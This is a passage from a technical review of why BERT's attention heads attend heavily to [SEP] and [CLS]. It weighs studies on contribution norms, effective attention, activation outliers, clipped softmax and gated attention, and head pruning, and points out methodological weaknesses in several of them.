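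Sun and Marasović extended the comparison to BERT models fine-tuned on GLUE tasks. On RTE, MRPC and STS-B, columns appeared in 37% to 47% of the ordinary attention maps but only 14% to 17% of the effective ones. In the last layer, [SEP] no longer dominated the effective attention from [CLS] on any task except SST-2, while attention from [CLS] to itself stayed about the same.

These figures are less reliable than they look. The image classifier that sorted the maps was trained on maps of ordinary attention, whereas effective attention can include negative weights and weights above 1. A more serious problem is that the share of diagonal maps on SST-2 rose from 6.1% to 11.5%, when it should hardly have changed. Brunner and colleagues note that effective and ordinary attention are identical for inputs below 64 tokens, and SST-2 reviews are usually far shorter than that.

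Padding could explain this. Sun and Marasović set a maximum length of 128 tokens and use it to state when a difference appears. If they padded every input to 128 tokens, the calculation would have included the padding's value vectors, and part of the difference would be an artefact. The original Wikipedia result doesn't have this problem, because most of those passages are about 128 tokens long.

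### Changes that are not small

A derivative describes only small changes around the current weights. The paper that Clark and colleagues cite for their gradient measure, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, in fact argues against relying on plain gradients for this reason. Its example is the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its derivative is zero, although raising $x$ from 0 to 2 changed the result from 0 to 1. In the same way, a tiny derivative at a [SEP] weight of 0.9 doesn't show what would happen if the weight fell to 0.1.

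Sundararajan and colleagues propose adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input, a method they call integrated gradients. In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) applied this method to the attention weights of fine-tuned BERT models. They scaled all the weights in a layer from zero to their actual values in 20 steps, averaged the derivatives and multiplied each average by the corresponding weight.

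One example comes from a single head and an MNLI pair that the model classified as a contradiction. [SEP] has large attention weights in this head but contributes little to the prediction. The largest contributions come from links between "don't" in one segment and "I know" in the other. In this example, at least, measuring at a flat point doesn't fully explain the small contribution of [SEP]. The scores also seem to identify something that matters to the model, since removing the two highest-scoring heads from each layer caused an extreme drop in accuracy.

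But Hao and colleagues' path passes through attention rows that sum to less than 1, down to rows of zeros, and a softmax can't produce such rows. As [SEP] loses weight along this path, no other token gains any. The method therefore handles large changes but, like Clark and colleagues' test, measures what [SEP] supplies and not how its weight reduces attention to other tokens.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a test that keeps the attention weights summing to 1. They set selected weights to zero in text classifiers simpler than BERT, rescaled the rest and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In 10 of the 16 models that process words in context before the attention layer, for over half of the test texts, removing weights in order of gradient changed the decision with fewer removals than removing them in order of size. This gives some support to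 Clark and colleagues' choice of gradients over raw weights, though for a different kind of model.

Applied to [SEP], this kind of test would separate the effect of its content from the effect of its weight. The row for "sat" in the small map for "the cat sat", where [SEP] has a weight of 0.60, shows the difference:

| Change to the row for "sat" | Head's output |
|---|---|
| none | (1.06, 0.66) |
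| set the value vector of [SEP] to zero | (1.00, 0.60) |
| set the weight of [SEP] to zero and rescale the other weights | (2.50, 1.50) |

Removing [SEP]'s value vector from the weighted sum hardly changes the output, but the output more than doubles if [SEP]'s attention weight is also removed and the other weights are rescaled to sum to one. For example, if [SEP] had 90% of the attention and a value vector of zero, this rescaling would make the output ten times as large.

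Serrano and Smith rescale the weights to keep the output from shrinking towards zero, which the model never encountered in training. In a head that usually gives [SEP] most of its attention, rescaling would instead make the outputs unusually large. Their unfamiliar size could then cause a drop in accuracy, so it would be better to move the weight in small steps and track the loss.

### Averages and the choice of loss

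Clark and colleagues average the absolute values of the derivatives, so positive and negative values can't cancel out. A very small average means most of the derivatives are small, but a few could still be large. If one attending token in 100 had a derivative of 1 for [SEP] and the rest had 0, the average would be only 0.01. The tokens with large derivatives could be the ones that get something useful from [SEP].

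In layer 12, most derivatives for masked language modelling are exactly zero, whichever token receives the attention. The loss depends only on the final vectors of the words the model has to predict, and other tokens can no longer influence those vectors after the last attention step. Averages for layer 12 are therefore low for every type of token unless they cover only the predicted positions.

The size of the derivatives also depends on how many words are masked. Clark and colleagues masked none when they extracted the attention maps, and they don't describe a separate procedure for the gradients. If the input includes the words the model has to predict, the model will usually get them right with high confidence, which makes $g_i$ short and all the derivatives small. Comparing [SEP] with other tokens would still be informative, but the absolute sizes would mean little.

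The choice of loss is a bigger limitation for testing the rival view, that [SEP] holds a summary of each segment. Such a summary would be most useful for next sentence prediction, but Clark and colleagues measured only the loss for masked words. Their test could miss BERT's use of [SEP] to predict whether two segments belong together. RoBERTa developed heavy attention to delimiters without training on that task, but BERT could still use [SEP] for it. Repeating the test with the next-sentence loss would check this directly.

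The test also has no separate category for [CLS], so it provides no evidence that the heavy attention to [CLS] in early layers is a no-op. Sun and Marasović's results give some reason for caution about assuming it is, since [CLS] kept its share in effective attention while [SEP] lost much of its share.

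## Does [SEP] add anything to a head's output?

In pre-trained BERT, [SEP] adds far less to a head's output than its attention weights suggest. Kobayashi and colleagues showed this in 2020 by measuring the vectors that tokens supply to the output. A year later, Sun and Marasović removed the part of each attention map that has no effect on the output, and much of the attention to [SEP] disappeared. Sun and Marasović's evidence is weaker because most of their inputs were short. The two studies disagree about [CLS].

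### Measuring what a token contributes

A value vector passes through the matrix $W_O$ before it reaches the token, so Kobayashi and colleagues combined the two steps:

$$f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Token $j$ then adds $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ to token $i$, and the length of that vector, $\alpha_{ij}\|f(x_j)\|$, measures token $j$'s contribution. They computed this length for 992 of Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia passages, which averaged 122 tokens.

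The length of $f(x_j)$ varies enough to affect how much a token contributes to a head's output. Its standard deviation within a head averages 22% of the mean, and in head 2-4, where it varies most, the longest vector is 13 times as long as the shortest. [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas receive large attention weights, as Clark and colleagues had found, but their contributions are generally small. Kobayashi and colleagues take this as support for the no-op hypothesis.

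*One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, spells out why short vectors lead to small updates. A sum of vectors can't be longer than their lengths added together:

$$\Big\|\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\Big\| \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

Suppose [SEP] has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.5, and all other vectors have length 5. The head's output then has a length of at most 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95. Without [SEP], its length could be up to 5.

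Kobayashi and colleagues add up the contributions within each category, so "small" here means small compared with all the ordinary words together. Their counts imply that a typical passage has two [SEP] tokens, about ten periods and commas, and roughly 110 other tokens, not counting [CLS]. Suppose the two [SEP] tokens get 50% of the attention, the 110 words get 40%, and the [SEP] vectors are a tenth as long as the word vectors. The words then contribute eight times as much in total, but each [SEP] still contributes about seven times as much as an average word. The layer averages therefore don't show that [SEP] adds less than a typical word does.

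A translation test suggests that contributions are more informative than weights. In a German-to-English system, Kobayashi and colleagues matched German and English words by picking the source word with the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. Part of the difference came from the end-of-sentence marker, which had large weights but short vectors, much like [SEP].

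### How weight and length cancel out

Kobayashi and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between attention weight and the length of $f(x_j)$. A value of −1 would mean that a larger weight always goes with a shorter vector.

| Attended token | Correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Period or comma | −0.25 |
| Other | −0.06 |

An invented example with two heads shows how the cancellation works:

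| Head | Weight of [SEP] | Length of its vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.40 |

Head A gives [SEP] eight times as much attention as head B but gets no more from it.

The small contributions in the layer averages show that the cancellation is large. The negative correlation shows only that short vectors tend to occur where the weight is high, which doesn't guarantee a large cancellation. If the lengths were 3.9 and 4.0, for example, head A would still have the shorter vector, but it would get 3.12 from [SEP] and head B only 0.40.

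An appendix to the paper describes the correlation as one between the attention weight and the whole contribution. This is probably a slip, since the main text and captions contradict it. If it were correct, the result would be even stronger, because more attention to [SEP] would go with a smaller contribution.

The correlation must come mostly from differences between heads. Within one head and one passage, a given [SEP] has the same vector for every token that attends to it. A head such as 8-10 can therefore vary how much [SEP] contributes to direct objects and to other words only by changing the attention weight.

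### Frequent words also have short vectors

Like delimiters, other common words tend to have short vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by their frequency in a reconstruction of BERT's training data, with the most frequent word at rank 1. The correlation between frequency rank and vector length, averaged over all heads, was 0.75. It was still 0.69 without the special tokens, periods and commas. Frequency rank had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06).

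BERT thus seems to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their vectors rather than by giving them less attention. This could explain part of the result for [SEP], which is the 28th most frequent of about 30,000 vocabulary entries. But periods and commas rank second and third, and the cancellation is much weaker for them, so frequency alone can't explain why attention weight and vector length have such a strong inverse relationship for [SEP].

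### Removing the part of a map that has no effect

Sun and Marasović used Brunner and colleagues' effective attention, which removes the part of an attention map that cancels out when multiplied by the value vectors. The remaining weights have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that produce the same output.

Take a head whose value vectors have only one coordinate, and a token that gives 0.90 of its attention to [SEP]:

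| | [SEP] | the | cat | padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Attention weight | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Effective attention without padding | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | – |
| Effective attention with padding | 0 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Smallest weights that sum to 1, without padding | 0.76 | 0.33 | −0.09 | – |

Every row of weights produces the same output, 0.15. The effective weight of [SEP] is zero because its value is zero.

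The last row follows a proposal by Naim and Asher in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024). They argue that effective attention is hard to interpret because it isn't a probability distribution, so they also require each row to sum to 1. They claim to prove that the resulting weights are never negative, but the −0.09 here is a counterexample. Under their rule, [SEP] keeps 0.76 of the attention even though it adds nothing to the head's output, so its disappearance from effective attention depends on not requiring rows to sum to 1.

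The share of vertical maps fell on all five of Sun and Marasović's GLUE tasks when Kovaleva and colleagues' image classifier sorted both kinds of map. The last column shows the range of the middle half of the input lengths, which Kim, Shen and colleagues (2021) counted in *Learned Token Pruning for Transformers*.

| Task | Vertical, ordinary attention | Vertical, effective attention | Input length in tokens |
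|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 27.9% | 11.5% | 42–78 |
| MRPC | 31.8% | 13.0% | 45–64 |
| QNLI | 27.9% | 5.1% | 39–61 |
| SST-2 | 17.6% | 14.6% | 18–33 |
| STS-B | 35.5% | 13.6% | 21–41 |

QNLI has the largest fall, but its figures for ordinary attention are the doubtful ones that nearly duplicate RTE's.

On the four sentence-pair tasks, most of the lost columns seem to have turned into blocks. On RTE, the block share rose from 4.5% to 32.6%, while the heterogeneous share fell slightly. Sun and Marasović suggest that effective attention makes it easier to find the features BERT uses for a task. But minimising the sum of squares also tends to spread weight evenly, and an evenly shaded map can look like a block, so the new blocks may be partly a product of the method.

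### Why the inputs need more than 64 tokens

Effective attention can differ from ordinary attention only if some value vectors are combinations of others, which generally requires more than 64 tokens. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues checked this in a one-layer model trained on film reviews (*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, 2021). The number of independent vectors equalled the review's length in tokens up to 64, then stayed at 64 for longer reviews.

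For shorter inputs, the method normally leaves the attention to [SEP] unchanged, however short the value vector of [SEP] is. Even a vector of length 0.001 counts in full if the other vectors can't reproduce it exactly. Kobayashi and colleagues note that effective attention shows only whether a weight cancels, whereas their measure also reflects how much a token adds and works for inputs of any length.

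Most of Sun and Marasović's inputs must have been too short for the method. Three-quarters of the STS-B inputs that Kim and colleagues counted have at most 41 tokens. If vertical maps are equally common on short and long inputs, removing all of them from the longest quarter would lower their share by about 9 percentage points, but the reported fall is 22 points.

The count covers validation inputs split by RoBERTa's tokenizer, while Sun and Marasović used test inputs and BERT. These differences are unlikely to explain such a gap. *AdapLeR* (2022) gives lengths for test inputs with BERT's tokenizer, and the medians are also below 64: 11 tokens for SST-2, 47 for QNLI and 53 for MRPC.

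Padding to the maximum length of 128 is therefore the most likely source of the differences. In the example above, padding received effective attention even though the head gave it none, and adding it halved the effective weight of "cat" without changing the head's output. If Sun and Marasović padded their inputs, the fall in vertical maps depends partly on how much padding they added, and the table can't show how much [SEP] contributes on GLUE tasks. Brunner and colleagues' result on longer Wikipedia passages is better evidence.

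### The disagreement about [CLS]

Kobayashi and colleagues found that [CLS] contributes little. Sun and Marasović, however, found that effective attention to [CLS] looks the same as ordinary attention, both from [CLS] in the last layer and from all other tokens across the layers. They mention the disagreement and call for a more formal comparison of the two methods.

Both findings can be true because the methods measure different things. A contribution is small if the vector is short. Effective attention stays high if no combination of other tokens could supply the same vector. Here is an invented head with two coordinates:

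| | [CLS] | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value vector | (0, 0.1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Attention weight | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Length of contribution | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Effective attention | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

[CLS] has the highest effective attention in the row even though it contributes the least. It keeps all of its weight because it is the only token with a nonzero second coordinate.

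Another difference is that Kobayashi and colleagues used pre-trained BERT on long passages, while Sun and Marasović used fine-tuned models on short ones. Fine-tuning trains the model to make its prediction from [CLS], which could also lead it to use information from [CLS] when computing other tokens' representations.

Brunner and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of model and input matters. When they applied effective attention to the pre-trained model on the same Wikipedia data that Kobayashi and colleagues used, [CLS] received less weight than periods and commas. In one layer 4 head, on one passage, the weight on both [CLS] and [SEP] vanished. The two methods therefore broadly agree on this data.

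The evidence that [CLS] keeps its attention is also imprecise. It comes from comparing coloured charts by eye, and the charts of ordinary and effective attention from the other tokens use different colour scales. Measuring contributions in the fine-tuned models, without padding, would show whether [CLS] adds more after fine-tuning.

### Adding nothing and adding a constant

Attending to [SEP] can change a token's representation even if [SEP] carries no information about the passage. Suppose [SEP] supplies the same vector, (0.5, 0.5), in every passage. If a token at (5, −2) attends to it with a weight of 0.8, [SEP] adds (0.4, 0.4) and moves the token to (5.4, −1.6). Later layers may depend on this shift, even though it contains no information about the words in the passage.

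*Attention Sink in Transformers* treats the no-op account and the idea of a constant "implicit attention bias" as separate explanations. Neither of the two BERT studies distinguishes between them. A short vector limits the size of a constant shift but doesn't rule one out.

There is good evidence of constant updates in a later model, LLaMA2-7B. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave it the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and separated out the updates from the two tokens that received the most attention, "Summer" and the first period. These updates were nearly identical for all the attending tokens, and very similar for other prompts.

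The vectors of those two tokens contain up to four extremely large numbers. When Sun and colleagues set these numbers to zero in one layer, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these numbers being large, but they don't have to vary with the input.

This doesn't prove that the constant update itself is essential. The large numbers also cause other tokens to attend to "Summer" and the period, so setting them to zero probably changed the attention weights too. The result also doesn't hold for every model. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites work by Owen and colleagues (2025) in which suppressing such numbers didn't harm some models.

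BERT's need for a constant vector from [SEP] is less obvious, because each layer already adds a learned fixed vector to every token after attention. Kobayashi and colleagues left this fixed vector out of their analysis because it doesn't depend on the other tokens. The size of [SEP]'s contribution, however, varies with the attention weight. If direct objects give [SEP] a weight of 0.1 in some head and all other words give it 0.9, the other words receive nine times as much of the same vector. Later layers could use this difference to tell the two groups apart, even though [SEP] itself supplies no information.

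Small shifts from several heads can also add up. The vectors that enter BERT's layers have an average length of about 20. In head 2-7, the shortest $f(x_j)$ of any token has a length of 1.35, so a token that gave it all its attention would move by about 7% of that average. Twelve shifts of this size, one from each head in a layer, would move the token by about 16 if they all pointed the same way, but by about 5 if they were at right angles to one another. The average lengths in single heads can't distinguish these cases.

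A direct test in BERT would keep the attention weights fixed and replace the vector that [SEP] supplies, once with zero and once with its average over many passages. If neither replacement changed the predictions, attending to [SEP] would be strictly a no-op. If only the zero vector made the predictions worse, BERT would be relying on a constant contribution from [SEP]. If both replacements made them worse, [SEP] would be supplying information specific to the passage.

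## Why does training produce this behaviour, and what happens when it is removed?

BERT's heads may rely on delimiters because the softmax gives them no direct way to add nothing. Bondarenko and colleagues tested this explanation by training BERT models whose heads do have one. Extreme values inside the models almost disappeared, and predictions of masked words improved slightly. This is good evidence about where the extreme values come from, but weaker evidence about why heads attend to delimiters.

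### From an idle head to extreme values

Bondarenko and colleagues work on quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and energy. Eight bits allow 256 levels, and a few extreme values can ruin a quantized model by forcing those levels far apart. If a layer's values range from −735 to 735, the levels are almost 6 apart, and ordinary values near 1 all round to zero.

One proposed explanation is that a head sometimes needs to leave a token unchanged. Its attention weights for that token must still sum to 1, so it has to attend to something. Common tokens that carry little information are convenient, because the head can learn small value vectors for them without losing anything useful.

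All the other tokens must then get almost no weight, which requires [SEP] to score much higher than they do. In a 128-token input with two [SEP] tokens, each [SEP] score must be 8.7 higher than the others to leave the other 126 tokens 1% of the attention in total. Each further tenfold reduction in their share requires increasing the gap by another 2.3.

Layer normalisation makes such gaps harder to produce, since it rescales every vector to a standard spread. Take a vector of 768 numbers in which one coordinate is extreme and the others have a spread of 1:

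| Extreme coordinate before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 |
| 30 | 20.3 |
| 100 | 26.7 |

Before learned scaling, layer normalization cannot output a value above 27.7, the square root of 767. The feed-forward network in the previous layer therefore has to produce a very high value for a moderately high one to remain after normalization. Because the softmax never outputs an exact zero, some gradient always remains, so the extreme values keep growing as training continues.

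The normalisation step doesn't strictly limit the gap, because larger query and key matrices would also widen it, as would the learned scale that layer normalisation applies afterwards. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Outlier Suppression* that this scale amplifies BERT's extreme values, for example at coordinate 308. But the scale is the same for every token, so it can't single out [SEP] on its own.

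The gradient for a score is proportional to its attention weight, so growth should slow as the weight shrinks, unless the optimizer compensates for small gradients.

The values seem to grow larger than necessary. In a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on QNLI, Wei and colleagues reduced all values between 10 and 100 to 10 at one point inside the feed-forward networks. Accuracy stayed at 91.02%, and the change affected only about 3% of tokens. Reducing the values further lowered accuracy to 85.93%.

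### Where the extreme values occur

Bondarenko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and recorded the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11 to locate the extreme values. They counted a value as an outlier if it was more than six standard deviations from the mean. Over 97% of the outliers were at [SEP], periods and commas. If 5 of the 39 tokens in an average MNLI pair are delimiters, an even spread would put only 13% there. The outliers occurred in only 7 of the 768 coordinates, mostly coordinates 180 and 720.

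They then looked at example attention maps from the third head. On some inputs, nearly all tokens gave almost all their attention to delimiters with small value vectors. On others, the head updated some tokens and left the rest nearly unchanged, much like Clark and colleagues' direct-object head.

The choice of this head is hard to justify. Bondarenko and colleagues divided the 768 coordinates into 12 blocks of 64 and assigned coordinate 180 to the third head because it falls in the third block. But every head computes its queries, keys and values from all 768 coordinates, so coordinate 180 doesn't belong to any one head. The maps show examples of heads that add little, but they don't show that those heads are connected to the outliers.

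### Two ways to let a head do nothing

A redesign gives more direct evidence, because it changes the supposed cause. Bondarenko and colleagues' clipped softmax stretches the attention weights and then cuts off anything below 0 or above 1:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,\alpha_{ij} + \gamma,\ 0,\ 1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\ \gamma \le 0$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.1$, the row for "sat" in the small map changes from (0.05, 0.05, 0.20, 0.10, 0.60) to (0, 0, 0.12, 0.01, 0.56). Two weights are now exactly zero, although the scores have not changed, and the row sums to only 0.69.

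Their other design, gated attention, keeps the ordinary softmax and multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

$$o'_i = \sigma\big(G(x_i)\big) \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $G$ is a small learned network, with a separate one for each head. If the gate is 0.01, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. The simplest version of $G$ increases the size of BERT-base by less than 0.009%.

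They trained BERT-base from scratch on Wikipedia and books, twice for each design. The table gives the largest absolute value in the output of the attention layers, averaged over validation texts. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts masked words, and lower is better. A model that always split its probability equally among four words, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 4.

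| Attention | Largest value | Perplexity | Perplexity after 8-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| Clipped softmax | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| Gated attention | 39.2 | 4.45 | 4.65 |

When Bondarenko and colleagues clipped the softmax only at the top ($\zeta = 1.03$, $\gamma = 0$), the largest value was 741, no better than before. The improvement therefore comes specifically from allowing weights of zero.

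Smaller outliers don't always come with better predictions, however. The best perplexity, 4.35, came with $\gamma = -0.01$, when the largest value was still 198. At $\gamma = -0.04$ the largest value fell to 19.8, but perplexity rose to 4.51. The gated result in the table is the best of seven versions. The other six had largest values between 58 and 177, still far below 735.

### What the redesign proves about motive

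Bondarenko and colleagues describe heads as trying not to update a token. Training only adjusts parameters to lower the loss, so this must mean that heads depend on delimiters because ordinary attention has no built-in way to skip an update.

The redesign supports part of this claim. The clipped softmax and the gate each let a head turn off its output, and both shrank the outliers, which suggests that lacking this ability helps cause them. Clipped weights pass no gradient back, so the clipped softmax could stop outliers from growing regardless of what the heads use delimiters for. The gate is clearer evidence because it leaves the softmax gradient in place, although it scales that gradient down when it closes.

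If heads attend to [SEP] only because they have no other way to leave a token unchanged, the share of attention going to [SEP] should fall sharply once they have one. Bondarenko and colleagues don't report the average share. Their example maps show that the redesigned heads still leave some tokens partly or wholly unchanged, but without strong outliers elsewhere. Heads could therefore still attend heavily to delimiters, with more moderate scores.

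The clipped softmax should make delimiters unnecessary. At $\gamma = -0.025$, the setting behind the clipped-softmax results in the table, every weight below 2.4% becomes zero. In a 128-token input, that threshold is about three times the weight each token gets when attention is spread evenly. A head that spreads its attention evenly would therefore output exactly zero, without needing large scores or a token with a small value vector. Counting how often the trained heads output zero this way would test the explanation more directly than measuring outliers.

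### Problems after fine-tuning

Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, repeated the clipped-softmax experiment with three sizes of BERT, and outliers shrank in all three. In BERT-base, the largest value fell from 3,857 to 79 and perplexity fell from 4.71 to 4.51.

Liao and Monz's ordinary BERT-base had outliers five times as large as those of Bondarenko and colleagues, although both teams trained on the same number of sequences. Liao and Monz used larger batches and a learning rate seven times as high. In their BERT-large, trained at the lower rate, outliers reached only 151. The need for a way for attention heads to do nothing may explain why outliers exist, but their size evidently depends on other things too.

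After fine-tuning, BERT-base averaged 81.7 on GLUE with the ordinary softmax and 68.2 with the clipped one. On STS-B, the correlation with human judgements fell from 85.3 to 41.8. Liao and Monz attribute the drop to input length. Every pre-training input had 128 tokens, whereas GLUE inputs vary in length and are usually shorter.

Their derivation assumes that the softmax clips no weights, which is impossible here because each row would then sum to −2.2. But a direct calculation leads to the same conclusion. At 128 tokens, a head can switch itself off by spreading its attention evenly, because every weight then falls below the 2.4% cutoff and is clipped to 0. In a 25-token film review, the even share is 4%, which is above the cutoff, so the weights sum to 0.4 instead of 0.

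Liao and Monz also tried a version that adjusts $\gamma$ to the length of the input. It raised the average to 73.8, still 8 points below ordinary BERT. The remaining loss could mean that ordinary attention to delimiters is useful for fine-tuning, or just that the correction is imperfect.

Length may also explain why the clipped softmax failed in OPT-125M, a model whose tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Clipping raised the model's perplexity from 15.84 to 16.29, while gating lowered it to 15.55. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for the failure. Liao and Monz point out that each token in OPT has a different number of tokens to attend to, so one fixed cutoff can't suit them all.

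### Removing outliers from a finished model

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, removed outliers after training instead of preventing them. Using a method introduced in *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021), they set the learned scale and shift of coordinates 308 and 381 to zero in the final normalisation of each layer. This changes only 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters but erases both coordinates from every token's vector after every layer.

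| Coordinates removed after fine-tuning | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 84.5% |
| two at random | 84.5% |
| 308 | 81.4% |
| 381 | 73.2% |
| 308 and 381 | 58.4% |

Always giving the most common answer would score about 35%. Removing both coordinates lowers the score by 26 points, far more than the combined 14-point drop from removing each one separately, so each seems to partly compensate for the loss of the other.

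Removing the two coordinates also changes the attention maps. Puccetti and colleagues show the maps of all 12 heads in the tenth layer for one MNLI sentence pair. Many of the intact model's maps have vertical stripes, which vanish without the two coordinates. The diagonals look stronger, but they attribute this to the softmax, which has to give the freed weight to other tokens.

To check that this wasn't specific to one input, they ran the intact model on 1,500 Wikipedia sequences and correlated the average attention each token received with the size of its value at coordinate 308 or 381. Most of these correlations were well above those for random coordinates, which were close to zero, but some in the first and last layers were negative. Without [CLS] and [SEP], the correlations varied more from head to head.

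These results show that the stripes depend on the two coordinates, but they don't show that losing the stripes causes the fall in accuracy. Removing a coordinate from every vector also changes the value vectors, the input to the feed-forward networks and the vector that the classifier receives. It changes the other 767 coordinates too, because layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the whole vector. If one coordinate is 30 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, removing it makes the others about 1.5 times as large after the next normalisation. The example maps also come from pre-trained BERT, whereas the accuracy figures come from fine-tuned models.

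A cleaner experiment would remove the two coordinates only where a head computes its queries and keys. This would change the attention maps without changing the value vectors or the residual connection in that layer.

BERT can also learn to work without these coordinates. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed both before fine-tuning in their 2021 study, MNLI accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, compared with 27.9 points when they removed them after fine-tuning. They didn't examine whether the stripes came back.

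### Two definitions of an outlier

The work of Puccetti and colleagues and that of Bondarenko and colleagues seem to fit together. One links outliers to stripes, and the other links them to the need for an off switch. But they don't mean the same thing by "outlier":

| | Bondarenko and colleagues | Puccetti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is extreme | a value for one token, over six standard deviations from the mean | the learned scale and shift of a coordinate |
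| Where | feed-forward output, layers 10 and 11 | final normalisation, across the layers |
| Other condition | none | removal does unusual damage on MNLI |
| Coordinates | seven, mainly 180 and 720 | 308 and 381 |

Coordinates 308 and 381 are among the seven that Bondarenko and colleagues identified, but they account for a minority of the outliers. In the 2021 study, Kovaleva and colleagues also found abnormally large values at the outlier coordinates for up to 95% of tokens, so these values aren't specific to delimiters. This is compatible with the figure of 97% at delimiters, because a learned shift moves every token's value, while the feed-forward network can produce an extreme value for [SEP] alone. Because of these differences, removing coordinates 308 and 381 doesn't test Bondarenko and colleagues' account.

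### Token frequency and the course of training

Puccetti and colleagues propose a different cause, which is that some words occur far more often than others in the training text. In pre-trained BERT, the size of a token's value at the outlier coordinates correlates with how often the token occurs in the training data. The peak correlation is about 0.5 before fine-tuning on MNLI and about 0.3 after.

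For coordinate 381, the correlation with token frequency is high in layers 4 to 6, where removing the coordinate also does the most damage. For coordinate 308, the correlation is highest in the early layers, but removing the coordinate hurts the prediction of masked words most in the late layers. Frequency therefore can't fully explain why removing these coordinates harms BERT.

To test for a causal effect, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models on altered text:

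| Training text | MNLI accuracy | Without the most damaging coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| one [SEP] per 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| [SEP] after every sentence, with many common tokens swapped for rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

They conclude that token frequency contributes to the outliers and that [SEP] is part of the effect. The results with swapped text support the general claim, though, as they acknowledge, that model was worse to begin with. The [SEP] result is harder to reconcile with their conclusion. Making [SEP] about ten times rarer left the model with one damaging coordinate instead of two, but removing that one lowered performance by 32 points instead of 13.

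This fits the off-switch account better, because a default token doesn't have to be frequent as long as it appears at least once in every input. But the model trained on swapped text also had [SEP] in every input and lost only 2.4 points, so availability isn't the whole explanation either.

The outliers appear early in training. In a medium-sized BERT that Kovaleva and colleagues trained for their 2021 study, the scales and shifts began to diverge after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss began to fall. Puccetti and colleagues caution that the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises, ended at about the same time.

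In saved versions of a BERT-base model trained for 2 million steps, the outlier coordinates were 218 and 674, so the positions depend on the training run. Removing them began to hurt accuracy after 80,000 training steps, and the damage grew until about 1 million steps and then fluctuated. The long growth is consistent with a gradient that never vanishes, although the loss of accuracy doesn't directly measure the size of the outliers. Measuring attention to [SEP] in the same saved versions would show whether the stripes appear before the outliers, as the off-switch account suggests.

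### Replacing a head's weights with uniform ones

A milder intervention is to replace a head's learned attention weights with equal ones. Kovaleva and colleagues did this in fine-tuned BERT models in 2019, and it sometimes raised scores. The largest gain from changing a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B to 1.2 on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, even changing a random head raised the score on average. Changing all 12 heads in the first layer raised the RTE score by 3.2 points, but on QNLI and MNLI, changing a layer could lower accuracy by up to 0.2 points.

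The gains are weak evidence that the learned weights do harm. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so a gain of 3.2 points is about nine examples. That gain is also the best of 12 layers tried, and the gain on MRPC is the best of 144 heads. With that many trials, some will look good by chance. The finding that so many changes do little damage is more convincing.

Making the attention weights uniform in one head or one layer seems to do little harm to BERT's performance, but when Guan and colleagues did this to a whole group of vertical heads, question-answering accuracy dropped sharply.

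### Do repeated patterns mean spare heads?

Kovaleva and colleagues concluded in 2019 that BERT has more heads than it needs, partly because the same attention patterns recur in many of them. This repetition alone isn't enough to support the conclusion, since heads with nearly identical stripes in their attention maps can still differ in the rest of their attention and in their value vectors.

Pruning, which removes heads for good, is a better test. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, pruned BERT-base on nine GLUE tasks. They multiplied each head's output by a number $\xi_h$, normally 1, and scored the head by how strongly the loss responds to it:

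$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}\left|\sum_i g_i \cdot o_i\right|$$

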